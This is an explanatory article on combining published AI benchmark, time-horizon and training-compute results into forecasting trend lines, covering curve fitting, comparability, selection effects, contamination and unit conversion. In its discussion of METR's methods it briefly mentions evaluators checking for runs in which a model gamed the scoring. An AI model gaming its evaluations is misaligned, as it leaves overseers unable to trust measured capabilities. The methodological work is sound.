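# Combining published results from different studies into one trend line for forecasting

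## What a pooled trend line is and which curves are fitted

A pooled trend line is a single curve fitted to results from several studies to describe or predict change. In AI, much of the data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and their test scores, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, both track trends in benchmark performance and training compute and then extrapolate them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

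### From four papers to one date

Suppose a reader wants to combine four publications on AI progress into one trend line that gives a date, such as the year AI systems will match human experts. Each publication uses a different unit. One gives percentages on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, where scores rose from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports time horizons in hours, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in running experiments, gives scores as a fraction of the distance from a naive baseline at 0 to an expert baseline at 1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines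 about 40 benchmarks.

To get from there to a date, the reader has to make six choices, in this order:

1. Which results to use: every model or only those that set a record on release, and which version of each test.
2. What unit to convert them to.
3. How to link the tests, which requires models or questions common to both.
4. What to average. The reader can put all the scores on one chart and fit one line, or fit a line within each paper and average the slopes.
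5. Which curve to fit.
6. How far to extend it, and with what margin of error.

Checking the line against what happened comes afterwards, although a forecaster can rehearse the check by hiding recent data and predicting them.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) illustrates several of these choices. The paper starts from METR's data on 32 models and keeps the ten whose names contain "gpt". It takes the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, divides it by GPT-4's value, takes the logarithm, fits a straight line and extends that line to the end of 2030. The paper did not need to link or average results, because METR had produced every value. The other choices still mattered, because the naming rule leaves out OpenAI's o3, which METR had measured in April 2025, and the line runs about five years past the data, which cover less than seven years.

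### What a published result consists of

A dot on a trend chart looks like a property of a model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats it as an observation that depends on several things at once. In slightly simplified notation:

Y(m, b, v, p, r, j, t) = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here m is the model, b the benchmark and v its version. The protocol p covers the prompt and any tools or agent software, r is the limit on how much computing the model may use while answering, j is the judge or scoring procedure, and t is the date of the observation. The model's underlying ability is θ, which may have several dimensions. The function h converts ability into a score on this version of the test, in a metric such as percent correct, and ε is error. Costa does not estimate the equation. The equation serves as a list of what can differ between two results and change their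 scores even when ability is the same.

METR's figure for GPT-5, a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, depends on how the model was tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators choose the software that gives a model its tools, run each task six times under a limit on time and output, and check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. Such details can change a trend as well as a single score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that allowing repeated submissions, or giving feedback after a submission, meaningfully changed results on at least some benchmarks. Newer models also often reached their higher scores only with larger compute budgets, so a trend measured at one small budget may understate recent progress.

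### Three charts that look alike

Charts of AI progress come in three kinds, and a rising line on one is easily taken as support for another.

The most common curve plots performance against time. Each dot is a different model at its release date, often from a different developer. Developers may have changed the compute, data and algorithms all at once between one dot and the next, and time stands in for all of these. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR calculates each model's horizon from its successes and failures on tasks, without using release dates. The exponential growth appears only when someone plots the horizons against release date.

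A plot of performance against training compute uses the same kind of dots but needs a compute figure for every model, which many developers do not publish. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, 43 have a compute estimate and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. Even if those seven fell on a smooth line, the line would not show whether the gains came from compute or from something that changed alongside it, such as better algorithms.

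Curves of loss against compute come from controlled experiments. Loss is a model's error in predicting data, usually text, so lower is better. One team trains a series of increasingly large models with the same recipe, records the loss of each and fits a curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Because the team sets the sizes, it can attribute the change in loss to scale with far more confidence than someone comparing commercial releases. The models are usually small, however. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that in most of them, all the models had under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude researchers can project a scaling law upward.

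A scaling law alone therefore cannot justify a line of benchmark scores against time. The forecaster also needs to know how scores depend on loss and how compute grew each year, and has to allow for changes in the training recipe.

### The exponential, the power law and the logistic

Most curves in this field follow one of three formulas. In the table, t is time, x is a positive quantity such as compute, and g and k are positive. A semi-log chart uses a logarithmic scale on the vertical axis only, and a log-log chart uses one on both axes.

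| Curve | Formula | Linear axes | Semi-log axes | Log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = a·e^(gt) | Rises ever more steeply | Straight line, slope g | Bends upward |
| Power law | y = a·x^b | Steepens if b > 1, flattens if 0 < b < 1, falls and levels off if b < 0 | Rises and flattens if b > 0, falls and levels off if b < 0 | Straight line, slope b |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | S-shape | Nearly straight at first, then level at the ceiling | Uneven S-shape |

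An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor over every equal interval. If its continuous growth rate is g, its doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, which gives g = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 per year and a doubling time of about nine months.

A power law has no doubling time. Instead, multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, so that doubling x multiplies y by 2^b. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 quantified their trend with a power law, typically of the form a·x^(−k) because loss falls as scale rises. If k were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut loss by about 11%. Many papers use a longer version, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022:

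L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this formula, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Because of E, total loss plotted against scale on log-log axes levels off toward E instead of following a straight line. The plot becomes straight only after the analyst subtracts E, which is itself an estimate.

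The logistic is the usual example of a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. It has a ceiling L and is steepest at its midpoint t₀, where it reaches half of L. Any score that cannot exceed 100% must eventually level off, so the logistic is a natural candidate for fitting scores on a single benchmark. Far below the ceiling, it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

Taking the logarithm straightens an exponential. The transformation that does the same for a logistic with a ceiling of 1 is the logit:

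logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The logit turns a proportion between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number: 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. If a score follows a logistic curve over time, its logit is k(t − t₀), a straight line. On this scale, the rise from 8% to 37% on Humanity's Last Exam is 1.9, and another rise of 1.9 would bring the score to about 80%. In percentage points, these gains are 29 and 43, so extending a straight line through raw percentages gives different forecast dates for reaching a given score than extending one through logits.

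A single chart can involve two of these curves. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic to the probability of success as tasks get longer, and reads the time horizon off that curve. It then fits an exponential to the horizons over time. The use of a logistic for each model is not evidence about whether progress will level off.

The choice of unit can also change which curve a trend appears to follow, so "linear progress" and "exponential progress" can describe the same data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits candidate curves to the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line in that analysis is therefore an exponential in hours, and an exponential is a double exponential in hours.

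### How a power law in compute becomes an exponential in time

Suppose performance follows a power law in compute, y = a·x^b, and compute grows exponentially, x = e^(gt), with units chosen so that x = 1 at the start. Substituting gives:

a·x^b = a·(e^(gt))^b = a·e^(bgt)

Performance then grows exponentially over time at rate bg. For example, if the compute behind each new model grew 2.5 times a year and b were 0.5, performance would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year and double every 18 months, twice as long as compute would take to double.

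When compute grows by a constant factor each year, a straight log-log line against compute and a straight semi-log line against time imply each other, so they are not independent evidence. The time trend also gives only the product bg, not b and g separately. A growth rate of 0.46 could come from b = 0.5 and g = 0.92, or from a smaller b and a larger g, and the two cases would produce different trends as soon as spending on compute changed. If compute grew by a constant amount each year instead, the same law would eventually produce a power law in time, and progress would slow if b were below 1.

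The substitution works for the logistic too. If a benchmark score is logistic in the logarithm of compute, and that logarithm rises steadily, the score is also logistic in time. Consistent with this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmark scores are roughly sigmoidal both as compute scales up and over time.

### Describing the past and predicting the future

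A trend line can summarize existing results or predict future ones. Its errors as a summary are the distances between the line and the data points. A close fit is evidence that the line summarizes the existing results well, but only weak evidence that it will predict future ones, because prediction also requires whatever produced the trend to continue.

For example, if a quantity doubles every year, with readings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 can pass within 2% of all five. Five years after the last reading, the exponential is at 512 and the logistic at about 340. After ten years, they are at 16,384 and about 940. A forecaster could not have chosen between the two curves from the five readings alone. Researchers have disagreed about this choice for METR's data. METR fitted an exponential to its results, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026)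 argues for a sigmoid using the same results.

A trend line can also produce forecasts that are too low. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fit its time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes extending the 2019–2025 trend to the end of 2026, which gave a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. In January she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's latest update. That is about double what the old trend implied, though the comparison is rough because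 the new figure comes from a task suite with longer tasks.

For this reason Epoch AI ranked its candidate curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. On three of its four capability measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for earlier models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

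Costa lists what a dated forecast needs that a description does not: a defined target, a variable that progress is assumed to follow, such as time or compute, and a rule for when the target counts as reached. The target is easy to get wrong because a line may fit results on its own test well when the reader's question is about something else. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from Epoch Capabilities Index scores with those OpenAI and Google report from internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

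## Deciding which published results can be joined

A trend line's slope depends largely on which data points the forecaster chooses. Researchers using overlapping lists of AI models have found doubling times for training compute of 3.4, 5.7 and 10.7 months. They all fitted an exponential, but got different answers because they included different models and years.

### When two scores are comparable

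Costa's equation works as a checklist for joining results. A forecaster can attribute the gap between two scores to ability and noise only if the model is the only thing that differs between them. Most of the examples in the table come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

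| Term | What can differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model (m) | Two versions may share a name | AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of its simulated cyberattacks |
| Benchmark (b) | Evaluators may use only some of the questions | AISI ran 12 FrontierMath problems and left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam |
| Version (v) | The maker may change the tasks | Horizons on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test do not seem to differ by a constant factor |
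| Protocol (p) | Tools, feedback and number of attempts | Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 17 points on average |
| Budget (r) | Tokens the model may use | Ten times as many tokens raised FrontierMath scores by about 12 points |
| Judge (j) | The person or AI model that grades answers | Costa cites a 2026 audit in which the same answers got different scores from a different AI judge |
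| Date (t) | Testing may come long after release | AISI published scores in June 2026 for Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025 |
| Error (ε) | Chance | On a single pass through 12 problems, one more correct answer adds about 8 points |

### The same model with a larger budget

AISI measured the effect of the token budget with the model held fixed. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released from May 2025 to March 2026. Each model attempted each task ten times, and it learned whether its submissions were correct in only five of those attempts. The researchers recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score, so they could compare average scores at the usual budget and at a much larger one.

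| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
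| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

A 12-point rise between two models on FrontierMath could therefore come entirely from a tenfold increase in token budget. Evaluators have made such an increase on that benchmark, from about 100,000 tokens to 1 million. A forecaster who drew one line through both sets of results would mistake the effect of the extra tokens for progress in the models. The same mistake would barely matter on HealthBench, so how strictly a forecaster needs to match budgets depends on the benchmark.

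The size of these gains may not carry over to published scores. AISI counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when nothing available to the model showed which one was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks.

Even at matched budgets, the gap between older and newer models depends on the budget size, because newer models tend to gain more from a large one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving relatively early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. The study recommends comparing model generations over a wide range of matched budgets.

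### Selective reporting and leaked questions

Developers choose which of their own results to publish. If a developer tries several prompts and budgets and reports the best score, that score will tend to be higher than one from a protocol fixed in advance. If every developer did this to the same extent every year, all the points would move up and the slope would hardly change, but if developers try more setups each year, the line becomes too steep.

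Readers often cannot tell which setup produced a score. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of how much AI developers disclose, found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but reveal little about their methods. The index measures disclosure, so it cannot show how much selective reporting has shifted any trend. Meta-analysts can correct for publication bias, but only when they have many separate studies of the same quantity. A more practical safeguard is to use scores from an outside evaluator that tested every model itself.

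Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, raises scores without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model would answer 40% of questions correctly without contamination, but has memorized the answers to a tenth of the test. Its score becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46%. If an earlier model of equal ability had seen none of the questions, the chart shows a gain of six percentage points even though ability did not change. The questions in a public test spread online over time, so newer models are more exposed to them. This error therefore tends to grow with release date and make the trend line steeper.

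Costa's audit includes contamination findings in its timeline of changes to benchmarks such as MMLU, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI, but it gives no estimate of how many points contamination added to scores. Fresh questions reduce contamination but create a new version of the test, which the forecaster must then link to the old one.

### Why the missing data are not random

Even comparable results are useful only if the forecaster has all the variables. Plotting time horizon against training compute, for example, requires both figures for every model. In Costa's sample, which draws on public records up to 12 August 2026, which figures are missing depends on whether a model is closed or open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

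| | Both figures | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27 systems) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35 systems) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The 19 closed systems without a compute estimate include every closed system from 2026 in the sample. Whether an estimate is missing therefore depends on who made the model and when. A forecaster who drops the incomplete rows is left with seven closed models, most of them older, and cannot tell from these whether the newest models follow the same relationship. Adding open-weight models does not help, because none in the sample has a METR time horizon.

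Costa compiled the audit alone and chose systems partly because they suited a comparison of compute with capability. The audit covers only a sample of systems and names four that it leaves out, so its percentages would change with a different selection. Companies probably are reluctant to disclose compute, though, since *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists training compute among the subjects on which they are most opaque. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because it added indicators and rated companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

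Small models are also more likely to be missing from the data. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for notable models or to have public documentation.

A forecaster can sometimes test whether missing data matters by estimating the missing values and checking whether the results change. When Epoch AI compared Chinese models with others, it estimated compute for 11 important models that lacked a figure, and the results did not noticeably change. It then dropped the models that still had no compute figure or publication date, leaving 2,233 of 2,361. Testing missing data this way works only where someone can make a reasonable estimate, which is hardest for the newest closed models.

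### Why repeated rows are not replications

Costa's record also contains 71 quantitative results, of which 62 are benchmark scores and the rest are field experiments and other estimates. METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 results (73%). Costa measured the concentration by squaring each source's share of the results and adding up the squares, which gave 0.542. The record names 16 sources, but its results are as concentrated as if about 1.85 sources (1/0.542) had supplied equal shares.

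The 52 rows are probably two time horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of 26 systems. METR derives both horizons from the same attempts at the same tasks. Even results for different models share tasks, testing software and statistical choices, so an error in any of these can affect every result. To replicate the results, another group would need to measure the same models with its own tasks.

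A standard formula shows how much shared error matters. If n measurements are equally noisy and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent measurements:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When estimating an average, 52 measurements whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are about as informative as 4.6 independent ones. For a slope, the effect depends on whether the shared error changes over time. An error that shifts every model's result by the same amount moves the line up or down without tilting it. Errors that grow over time are damaging because they tilt the line, for example if developers increasingly train their models on tasks like METR's. More results from METR would not reveal such an error.

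### How selection changed the trend in training compute

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reported that the compute behind leading AI results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012–2022. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold at the first rate and about 1,500-fold at the second.

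Both figures are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth for the five largest language models at any time at fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. An Epoch AI analysis from May 2024 shows how many other rates the same database can produce.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
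|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known results with high compute | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | 2012–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Unusually large models | 2016–2022 | 2.2× | 10.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest models at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest models at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 |
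| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models | 2020–2026 | 5× | 5.2 |

Moving the start date from 2010 to 2012 made almost no difference to Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of how fast compute doubles. Starting before 2010 would have mattered, because compute doubled only about every 21 months before then. The end date accounts for most of the disagreement with OpenAI. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to September 2012 through December 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure.

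The estimated doubling time for December 2017 to February 2022 was 4.5 months, so both halves had shorter doubling times than the 5.7 months for the whole period. This is possible because the first half's trend line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second half's starts at about 5 × 10^19, a factor of 20 lower. A single line fitted to all the data is shallower than either because it spans that drop.

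**Outliers.** Much of the distortion in the compute trend comes from AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that DeepMind built in 2017. Growth up to 2018 looked very fast because AlphaGo Zero was near the end of the chart. A 2021 analysis, which Sevilla and colleagues summarize, then concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 in 2020 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

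Epoch AI leaves both systems out of its growth estimate for the largest models since 2018 because, unusually, they spent most of their compute on simulating games to generate data. Including them lowers the estimate from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Their unusual use of compute is a better reason for exclusion than a poor fit to the line, since it does not depend on the slope.

Even the size of the outlier is uncertain. A list of models from Epoch AI gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and GPT-3 3.1 × 10^23, a ratio of nearly 500 instead of 1.5. On those numbers, AlphaGo Zero would not stand out. The estimates may differ because only one includes the simulated games. A forecaster who took one figure from each list would create a jump or a fall that never happened.

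**What counts as notable.** OpenAI included results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and disclosed enough to estimate it. The compute condition selects models by the quantity on the vertical axis. OpenAI left out of its fit several influential results that used little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI estimates that this work used about 1/900 of the compute of Google's 2016 translation system.

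Epoch AI now calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, received many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost over a million dollars to develop. Its 2024 analysis did not list cost among the criteria. Adding a cost threshold could raise the recent end of the trend by admitting expensive models that might not otherwise qualify.

Changes in the kind of model can have a similar effect. Notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from 2017 to 2024, but they started well below the largest AI systems and caught up around 2020. After that, the ten largest language models grew by a factor of about five a year. Extending the faster rate would have meant assuming that language models were still catching up.

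To identify frontier models, Sevilla and colleagues first picked out unusually large models by eye and then set a statistical threshold to match. Epoch AI later switched to the ten largest models at the time of release. On the same 2010–2024 data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year and the new one 5.3. The exact number of models matters much less, since any cutoff from the top five to the top 20 gives between 5.15 and 5.44. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found little change between the top five, ten and 15, or between start years from 2017 to 2019. Some of these trends are therefore robust to small changes in a rule but sensitive to replacing it.

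A forecaster in June 2020 would have faced a harder choice. The growth rate in data up to then was 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Forecasts using those two rates would have differed by a factor of about 15 by the end of 2023.

The largest models are also not always the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by about 56 over that period. A forecaster who combines compute growth among the largest models with score growth among the best performers joins trends from two different groups of models.

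### Charts that keep only records

Many charts show a model only if it beat every earlier one. This suits a question about the best available system, but the resulting line can never fall, and it tends to rise as more models are included, even if the models are no better on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is expected to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Models that scored above their true ability by chance are also more likely to set records.

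One extreme result can also keep later models from counting as record-setters. Sevilla and colleagues counted seven record-setting models for compute in 2016–2022. When they removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the count rose to nine, because models that had fallen short of those two now qualified. The doubling time was 7.5 months without the two AlphaGo models. With them, it was about a year according to the paper's text and 8.5 months according to its table.

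Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends only to record-setting models. Fitting to the top five or ten models at each date still follows the frontier and gives any single result less influence.

### Rules for including a result

The following rules apply before the forecaster looks at the slope:

1. Define the group of models first. "The most compute anyone has used", "the compute of a typical notable model" and "the compute of the best-performing model" call for different data.
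2. Include a score only if its source identifies the model, test version, tools, number of attempts, token budget and judge. A score without these details can appear on the chart, but should stay out of the fit.
3. Match the budget and number of attempts, or show that changing them has little effect on that benchmark.
4. Use one result per model and test. If there are several, choose by protocol and never by which is highest.
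5. Take all results from one evaluator where possible. Before adding a second evaluator, check that the two agree on models that both have tested.
6. Leave out scores on questions that were public before the model's training data ended, unless fresh questions give similar results.
7. For missing values, try a plausible high and a plausible low estimate as well as leaving the model out. If the slope changes much, report the range.
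8. Exclude an outlier only for a reason that would apply wherever it fell on the chart, and publish the fit with and without it.
9. Refit the line with other start dates and cutoffs, and without each developer and each source in turn. If these slopes vary more than the statistical interval allows, the interval is too narrow.

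## Converting different scores to a common unit

Results from different studies may come in different units, such as percentages, hours or fractions of human performance. Converting them to a common unit assumes that equal steps in that unit represent equal progress. Forecasters can rarely confirm this from the scores alone, but the assumption affects whether a trend looks steady, accelerating or slowing.

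### What equal steps mean in each unit

In the table, p is the fraction of questions a model answers correctly, c is the fraction it would get right by guessing, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.

| Unit | Formula | Equal steps mean | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | p | The same number of extra correct answers | Questions differ in difficulty, and scores stop at 100% |
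| Chance-corrected accuracy | (p − c)/(1 − c) | The same share of questions answered without guessing | Models that can rule out some options guess better than c |
| Log error rate | −ln(1 − p) | The same percentage cut in errors | Faulty questions put a floor under the error rate |
| Logit | ln(p/(1 − p)) | The same multiplication of the odds of a correct answer | Near 0% or 100%, one question moves the result a lot |
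| Percentage of human performance | p/p(human) | The same fraction of a human group's score | The result depends on which people took the test |
| Standardized effect size | (p₂ − p₁)/SD | The same number of standard deviations | The spread depends on which models are in the sample |
| Human task time | Task length at a fixed success rate, usually in logarithms | The same multiplication of task length | Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI |

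Chance correction matters most when two tests have different numbers of options. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has four options per question, while most questions on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, have ten. A raw score of 40% becomes 20% after correction on MMLU and 33% on MMLU-Pro. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so its corrected score will still include some lucky guesses as if they were knowledge.

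The log error rate suits questions about reliability because halving the errors always adds 0.69. However, faulty test questions distort it. If 3% of a test's answer key is wrong, a perfect model would score 97%. A rise from 90% to 95% then cuts the avoidable errors from 7% to 2%, a log gain of 1.25, while the total errors fall from 10% to 5%, a gain of only 0.69.

Logits have a similar problem at both ends of the scale, where chance has far more influence. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer adds 0.04 to the logit at 50% but 0.70 at 98%. The mix of questions can also hide progress. If half of a test is very easy and half is very hard, models will stay near 50% through a long stretch of real improvement, and no formula applied to the total score can recover that improvement.

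A model's score as a percentage of human performance can change with the comparison group. A model that scores 63% is at 105% of human performance compared with crowd workers who average 60%, and at 70% compared with experts who average 90%. Costa argues that researchers who measure a human baseline should state who took part, give people and models the same tools and time, and report the baseline's margin of error.

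Researchers in medicine and education compare trials that measured outcomes on different scales by using standardized effect sizes, which express differences in standard deviations. This makes sense when the participants represent a population, because the standard deviation then describes how much that population varies. AI models on a leaderboard are not a sample from such a population. A ten-point gain is one standard deviation if the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only half of one if adding old, weak models raises it to 20.

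### Two gains in seven units

Suppose one model's score on a test goes from 50% to 60%, and another's goes from 90% to 95%. Which model improved more depends on the unit. The table assumes four answer options per question, a human score of 90% and a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Unit | 50% to 60% | 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy (points) | 10 | 5 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy (points) | 13.3 | 6.7 |
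| Percentage of human performance (points) | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Standardized effect size | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Arcsine effect size | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Log error rate | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Logit | 0.41 | 0.75 |

In the top four rows, the gain from 50% to 60% is twice the other gain. These conversions only shift or stretch the raw scores, so they cannot change the relative size of two gains on a single test. They matter when the forecaster combines tests that have different guessing rates or human scores. The arcsine effect size, 2·arcsin(√p), which statisticians use for proportions, makes the two gains almost equal. With log errors and logits, the other gain is larger than the gain from 50% to 60%.

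The choice of unit should depend on the purpose of the forecast. If a company must pay someone to fix every mistake, the second model has halved that cost per task, while the first has cut it by a fifth. But the first model gained twice as much as the second if the aim is to forecast how many more tasks a model can do.

### How a unit can create acceleration

The same thing happens with a trend. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50% in one year and 73%, 88% and 95% in the next three.

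| Unit | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy (points) | 23 | 15 | 7 | Slowing |
| Logit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Steady |
| Log error rate | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.88 | Accelerating |

All three rows describe the same four scores. If x is the raw score at time t and f is the conversion, the acceleration in the new unit is:

d²f/dt² = f′(x)·x″ + f″(x)·(x′)²

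The first term is the rescaled acceleration in the raw score. The second comes from the curvature of the conversion and disappears only if f is a straight line. Among conversions that keep scores in the same order, the choice doesn't affect whether models improved, but it can affect whether improvement sped up. A claim of acceleration is therefore much stronger if it holds in every unit that suits the question.

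The size of an improvement in time horizon also looks different in hours than in doublings. Cotra gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That increase of about seven hours is larger than all earlier progress combined, but it is only about 1.3 doublings, compared with about six from GPT-4, at four minutes, to Opus 4.5.

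### The dispute over emergent abilities

An older argument about sudden jumps in ability was largely about units. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities that appeared only in larger models and so could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

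Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability q, and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer. If the tokens are independent, the score is q¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
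|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

As models get larger, their accuracy per token rises steadily, but the share of answers they get entirely right seems to rise suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, performance improved smoothly with model size.

A scoring rule can produce a jump in performance by itself, but using a smoother rule does not remove every jump. Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring.

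The forecaster still has to choose which score to predict. Someone who needs a working program may get nothing from one that is 90% right, so a jump in perfect answers matters to that person even if the underlying change is smooth. Partial credit is still useful because it can show progress while the score being forecast is close to zero.

### Testing whether two versions share a scale

A forecaster who joins results from an old and a new version of a test needs to know how scores on one relate to scores on the other. Costa tested this with systems that had taken both, using the equation:

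g(new score) = α + β·g(old score) + ε

Here g is the chosen unit and ε is error. If β is 1, the versions differ by a constant amount in that unit, so a trend has the same slope on both. If β is above 1, gains look larger on the new version.

| Versions | Shared systems | Unit | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 | 7 | Logarithm of time | 1.206 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 6 | Logit | 0.976 |
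| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 6 | Probit (like the logit, but using the normal distribution) | 1.043 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 6 | Raw score | 1.312 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 6 | Logarithm of score | 1.984 |

For METR's test, the 95% interval for the slope is 1.021 to 1.390, and the slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa leaves out any one system. A slope of 1.206 would turn a doubling time of seven months on version 1.0 into 5.8 months on version 1.1, with no change in the models. Across the 95% interval, the new doubling time would range from 5.0 to 6.9 months. A chart with old models on version 1.0 and new ones on version 1.1 could therefore show an acceleration that came partly from the change of test.

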